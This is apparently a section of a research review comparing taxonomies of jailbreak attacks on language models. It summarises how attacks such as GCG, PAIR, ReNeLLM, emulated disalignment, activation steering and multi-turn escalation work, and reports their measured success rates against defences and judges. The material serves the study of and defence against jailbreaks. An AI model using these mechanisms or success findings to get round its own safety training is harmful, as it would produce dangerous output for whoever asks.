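The table classifies four familiar attacks under the survey's scheme and under three other taxonomies. PAIR, in which a second LLM repeatedly rewrites a request, is the example of a neural prompt-to-prompt attack.

| Attack | Dong and colleagues | Giarrusso and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Iyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Inference-time: token-level template | Outside the seven families: automatic attack, by optimisation | White-box optimisation, with a black-box label as well | Safety bypass by obfuscation |
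| PAIR | Inference-time: neural prompt-to-prompt attack | Outside the seven families: automatic attack, by LLM refinement | Black-box: LLM-generated attack | Safety bypass by persuasion |
| Role-play prompt | Inference-time: implicit heuristic template | Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Black-box: behaviour vulnerability, and intent concealment where it applies | Safety bypass by persuasion |
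| Harmful fine-tuning | Training-time attack | **No place** | White-box: model modification | **No place** |

Iyer and colleagues classify an attack method by the prompts it produces, so PAIR and the role-play prompt share a cell in the grid. That grouping may suit someone building a filter for incoming prompts. The survey's division would be more useful to someone watching for repeated queries, since PAIR refines its prompt over several queries, while a role-play prompt can work the first time.

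GCG's place under obfuscation is more doubtful. A GCG prompt leaves the harmful request in plain words and adds a string of tokens. If the string contains no hidden message, a model that could decode any message would probably still be vulnerable to the attack.

Two of the schemes omit harmful fine-tuning because it was outside their scope. Giarrusso and colleagues studied only prompts. Iyer and colleagues left out attacks on training because these require a different threat model and other surveys already cover them. Their software found 414 types of training-phase attack, which they published with the dataset but kept out of the grid.

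## Where the taxonomies disagree, and the evidence

Some differences between these taxonomies reflect only what each team needed. Others depend partly on facts that can now be checked against experiments and literature counts from 2025 and 2026, such as whether one class of attack succeeds more often than another.

### Is a way of making prompts a kind of attack?

Dong and colleagues give automatic search and LLM rewriting their own classes, alongside the templates that people write. Iyer and colleagues instead put methods of discovering attacks in a separate category, attack generation, outside their five categories of attack. This category holds 77 of the taxonomy's 507 leaves, and 606 of the 932 papers mention something in it. They count GCG and the strings it produces as two different entries.

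The argument for this is that a model gets no information about where a prompt came from, so the same prompt would have the same effect whether a person or a program wrote it.

Giarrusso and colleagues separated "automatic attacks" from their seven families because some students used trigger strings that earlier researchers had found with a program. Twelve of the 51 conversations using these strings succeeded (23.5%), a higher rate than in any of the families. The strings would fit most naturally under encoding and obfuscation, which had the lowest success rate of the seven (13 of 139, or 9.4%). Including them there would raise that family's rate to about 13% and move it to the middle of the ranking, assuming no conversation appears in both groups.

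In the survey's defence, the way an attacker makes a prompt affects how much computation the attack takes, what access it needs and how easily a defender can detect it. The evidence on computation is good. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens 13 attacks used against Llama 3 8B Instruct in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*. The four attacks that used the fewest tokens, between about 900 and 3,900, all apply a fixed change, such as translating the request or presenting it as code. The other nine use a second model or repeated attempts, and took from 5,700 to 444,000 tokens. Hong and colleagues found a similar gap. Their four white-box search methods averaged 59 queries per prompt, while no group of black-box attacks averaged more than four, although these counts can include calls to helper models.

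The argument is weaker for access, because an attacker needs white-box access to find a GCG string but not to reuse it. It is weakest for detectability, because a perplexity filter scores the text regardless of who or what wrote it. Programs produce both token-level and expression-level templates, and Dong and colleagues themselves separate the two by what the resulting text looks like.

So how a prompt is made is mainly a guide to the resources an attack needs. A direct test would run similarly worded prompts, some written by people and some generated by programs, against the same defences. If the results matched, it would be better to record how a prompt was made as a separate label than to treat it as a class of attack.

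### Does each attack fit one class?

Dong and colleagues first divide attacks into those that change the prompt and those that change the weights, but two of the attacks they place under training time fit neither group.

One is emulated disalignment, which compares a safety-trained model's token probabilities with those of its earlier version and pushes the output away from what safety training taught. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as "training-free" in its abstract. Dong and Zhou co-authored both that paper and the survey, so they knew this when they classified the attack. Its output provably imitates that of a model fine-tuned to be unsafe, so they probably classified it by its result rather than by what the attacker does. The other is the trojan activation attack, which steers a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while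 processing text) in a harmful direction.

Both attacks interfere with the computation between prompt and reply, without relying on rewording the request or fine-tuning the model, and the survey has no class for them. Hong and colleagues classify such attacks under the manipulation of decoding (the choice of each token) and under edits to a model's activations. The distinction matters for defence because screening fine-tuning data is a sensible precaution against most training-time attacks but does nothing against emulated disalignment. Withholding token probabilities would block it, but only for a model whose weights are private. Adding a third branch for attacks on the running model would fix the survey's scheme with little change to the rest.

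Overlap between classes is harder to fix. Xu and colleagues handle it by assigning each attack to one of seven types according to its dominant mechanism, while Hong and colleagues give an attack every label that applies. The same attack can therefore get quite different labels. GPTFuzzer, for example, starts from complete jailbreak prompts and searches through mutated versions of them. Xu and colleagues call it template-based, and it is the only attack of that type in their overview. Hong and colleagues label it as both heuristic search and LLM-generated, and group it with PAIR. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and nests it in a task such as completing code, is a heuristic template in the survey, a strategy-based attack for Xu and colleagues, and LLM-assisted for Hong and colleagues. All three labels for ReNeLLM are correct, because each describes a different part of the attack.

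Overlap is even more common when people attack a model by hand. Giarrusso and colleagues' counts for the seven families add up to 2,296 across only 1,364 conversations. The most effective pair of techniques, a forced opening and a mixture of harmless and harmful aims, worked in 6 of 20 conversations. A rule that kept only the dominant technique would have hidden this combination.

Assigning each attack to a single class is still useful because the class counts then add up to the total number of attacks. Hong and colleagues themselves sorted their 20 attacks into five non-overlapping groups before comparing results. The best compromise may be to allow each attack several labels in the catalogue but assign it to one group for analysis, provided the researcher explains how they chose the groups.

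To test whether people apply their grid consistently, Iyer and colleagues had annotators double-code 115 attacks. The annotators agreed on the cell 86% of the time. When Claude Opus 4.6 reclassified 200 attacks that Gemini had sorted, the two models agreed on the attacker's target in 94.5% of cases but on the exact cell in only 80.5%. Most of the disagreements were about technique. It seems easier to agree on what an attack is for than on how it works. That is a problem for any scheme built on technique, including the survey's. Repeating the exercise with the survey's classes and with Xu and colleagues' types would show whether coders can agree on an attack's dominant mechanism.

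### Do the classes predict success?

If classes captured something important about attacks, one might expect some classes to work better than others. Hong and colleagues ran the broadest test of this, with 11 models, 20 attacks, nine defences, three automated judges and 100 harmful queries. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, ran through online services, and the other five, including Llama 3.1 8B, were open-weight. Half of the queries were ones that models often answered without any attack, and the other half they rarely answered. The test covered 1,662 combinations of model, attack and defence. Other combinations were impossible because some attacks and defences need white-box access.

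Hong and colleagues left out one method at a time and found that the rankings of groups depended on individual methods. On the online models, prompt transformation (encodings, translation and similar changes) had an advantage of 2.3 percentage points, which became a deficit of 1.7 when they left out one encoding attack, CodeChameleon. On the open-weight models, LLM-assisted search had an advantage of 3.9 points, which became a deficit of 2.0 without GPTFuzzer.

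Xu and colleagues' results support the other side. They tested 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, and concluded that the most effective and widely applicable attacks were mainly strategy-based or multi-round. But they tested only one multi-round attack, ActorBreaker, which had an average success rate of 61%. The four strategy-based attacks ranged from 26% for DrAttack to 67% for ReNeLLM. They averaged 49%, against 45% for the two LLM-based attacks, but would average only 43% without ReNeLLM, so this ranking also depends on one method.

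Choices unrelated to an attack's class can affect its success more than the class does. ABJAttack uses a helper model to write part of the disguise. When Hong and colleagues changed only the helper, the attack's success rate against Qwen3-8B varied from 27% to 61%. GPT-5.2, the most capable helper, sometimes refused to help and did worse than Vicuna-13B, an older model without strong refusal training.

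A defender also can't reliably tell from an attack's class which defence will work. Hong and colleagues put GCG and IFSJ, a white-box search attack, in the same group. RPO, a defence that adds a tuned safety text to the prompt, cut IFSJ's success rate by 36 points but made GCG more successful.

One pattern held in all 15 exclusions the team tried, under two different judges. Open-weight models were more likely than online ones to give a harmful answer to a plain request but not to its disguised version. With prompt transformation, this happened on 24.1% of prompts for open-weight models and 4.7% for online ones. For attacks that split up a request or conceal its purpose, the rates were 21.4% and about 4%, respectively.

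The likely explanation is that the open-weight models often could not follow the disguised request. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55% of plain requests, but to an average of only 25% under black-box attack. This drop reflects inability, so it would be misleading to call it safety. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, also found that smaller models can have lower attack success rates because they fail to follow complicated jailbreaks. This fits Wei and colleagues' argument that a more capable model may be more vulnerable to encodings. So class may be a better guide to how an attack fails than to how often it succeeds. However, the two groups of models also differed in safety training and in how companies served them, so size alone may not explain the gap.

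All of these figures depend on the judge. Hong and colleagues had the judge from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, assess saved replies to ABJAttack twice, once with the disguised prompt and once with the original harmful request. They gave their main judge, based on GPT-4.1 mini, only the reply.

| Helper model | Harmful, judged with the disguised prompt | Harmful, judged with the original request | Harmful, judged on the reply alone |
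|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 89.0% | 18.0% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.0% | 10.0% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.8% | 6.2% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 3.0% | 27.0% |

The replies in each row are identical, but the verdicts differ by as much as 87 points. Showing the judge the disguised prompt may make a harmless reply look worse, while showing it the original request may lead it to miss a harmful reply to the disguised version. This is a particular problem when comparing classes, because the choice of prompt can greatly change a jailbreak's score but cannot affect the score of a plain request, which has no disguised version.

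Huang and colleagues tested eight existing judging methods on 330 replies that people had labelled, after removing the obvious refusals. Accuracy ranged from 29% to 81%. One method reached 78% without recognising a single successful attack, because about 78% of the replies came from failed attacks. Hong and colleagues had no human labels to check their judges against, so nobody knows which column of the table is most accurate.

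Giarrusso and colleagues report results from people rather than standard attack programs. Attacks succeeded in 185 of their 1,364 conversations. Requests with no technique worked 6.4% of the time, while success rates for the seven families of techniques ranged from 9.4% for encoding and obfuscation to 17.2% for manipulating the conversation, which they call data poisoning. Techniques appear to help, but the ranking of the families is weak evidence of which work best, because the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. One task, getting round an arbitrary restriction, had a success rate of 48%, so a family could rank high simply because students used it on easy tasks.

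They also tested whether a taxonomy helps a detector, which may be a fairer test of a scheme designed for detection. GPT-5 read the user's side of 91 successful attacks and judged whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It recognised 65.9% without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. With the taxonomy, it caught 13 attacks it had missed and missed two it had caught, which would be surprising if the taxonomy had no effect. GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques, identifying on average only 26% of the families present with the taxonomy and 22% without it.

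The sample is small and comes from a single small model, and the team had refined the taxonomy using the same conversations. More seriously, the test contained no harmless conversations, so a detector that labeled every conversation a jailbreak would have scored 100%. The team also didn't test another taxonomy, and a plain list of common tricks might have helped just as much.

A better experiment on attack success would include several attacks from every class, use the same helper models for all of them and check the judges against human labels. It would then test whether class predicts how well an attack method left out of the analysis succeeds. For detection, researchers could give the same model each rival taxonomy in turn and include harmless conversations in the test.

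### Does the scheme still cover the field?

The survey has no class for attacks that develop over several turns, instructions hidden in outside data, or attacks through images. It covers only text conversation, which is a good reason to leave out image attacks and hidden instructions that make a model misuse its tools.

This answer works poorly for multi-turn attacks, because a conversation normally has several turns. Three of the datasets the survey lists contain dialogues. The survey also cites a multi-step attack on ChatGPT's privacy protections, but puts it under deceptive scenarios, a category that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

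The evidence suggests that multi-turn attacks deserve their own category. In Xu and colleagues' tests, ActorBreaker succeeded 53% of the time against o1-mini, while seven of the other 12 attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. A defence that inspects a model's internal state stopped most single-turn attacks almost completely, but it cut ActorBreaker's success by only 32% on Mistral and 46% on Llama. ActorBreaker is only one method, but Giarrusso and colleagues found something similar among their students. Gradual escalation, used alone, worked in 12 of 36 conversations, compared with an overall success rate of about 14%. Hong and colleagues' experiments didn't test multi-turn attacks, because their software supports only single-turn conversations with the target.

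Iyer and colleagues' corpus shows a gradual shift across the field. Attempts to bypass safety training fell from 92% of distinct attacks in the second half of 2023 to 74% in the first half of 2026, while the hijacking of systems and tools rose from 5% to 16%. The number of attacks grew in every category, but safety bypasses grew more slowly than the rest.

These percentages describe the attacks researchers publish, which may differ from the ones criminals prefer. They also depend on one database of English-language papers, whose owner does not publish its inclusion criteria. Coverage is uneven over time, with three papers from the first half of 2023 and 305 from the first half of 2026. When Iyer and colleagues checked the corpus against the references of an independent survey, it contained only 8 of 26 relevant attack papers, although their taxonomy already covered the techniques in the other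 18. The exact figures may be unreliable, though the direction of the trend is believable.

The shift also affects the survey's gaps differently. Of the 49 leaves for instructions hidden in outside data, 45 concern hijacking systems and tools, which the survey did not set out to cover. But 53 of the 61 leaves for attacks through images, sound and other media concern harmful output. An attacker who uses an image may want the same reply as one who uses a template, so leaving images out now omits many attacks on the kind of safety the survey covers.

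Many of the newer attacks could probably fit into the survey's existing taxonomy. Its distinctions between ways of making an attack still apply, since a person can design an image by hand, a program can search for one, and a second model can plan a conversation over ten turns. But the taxonomy doesn't record which channel an attack uses or how many turns it takes. Iyer and colleagues have published their attack records, so researchers could classify a sample of recent attacks with and without these two details and count how many still don't fit.
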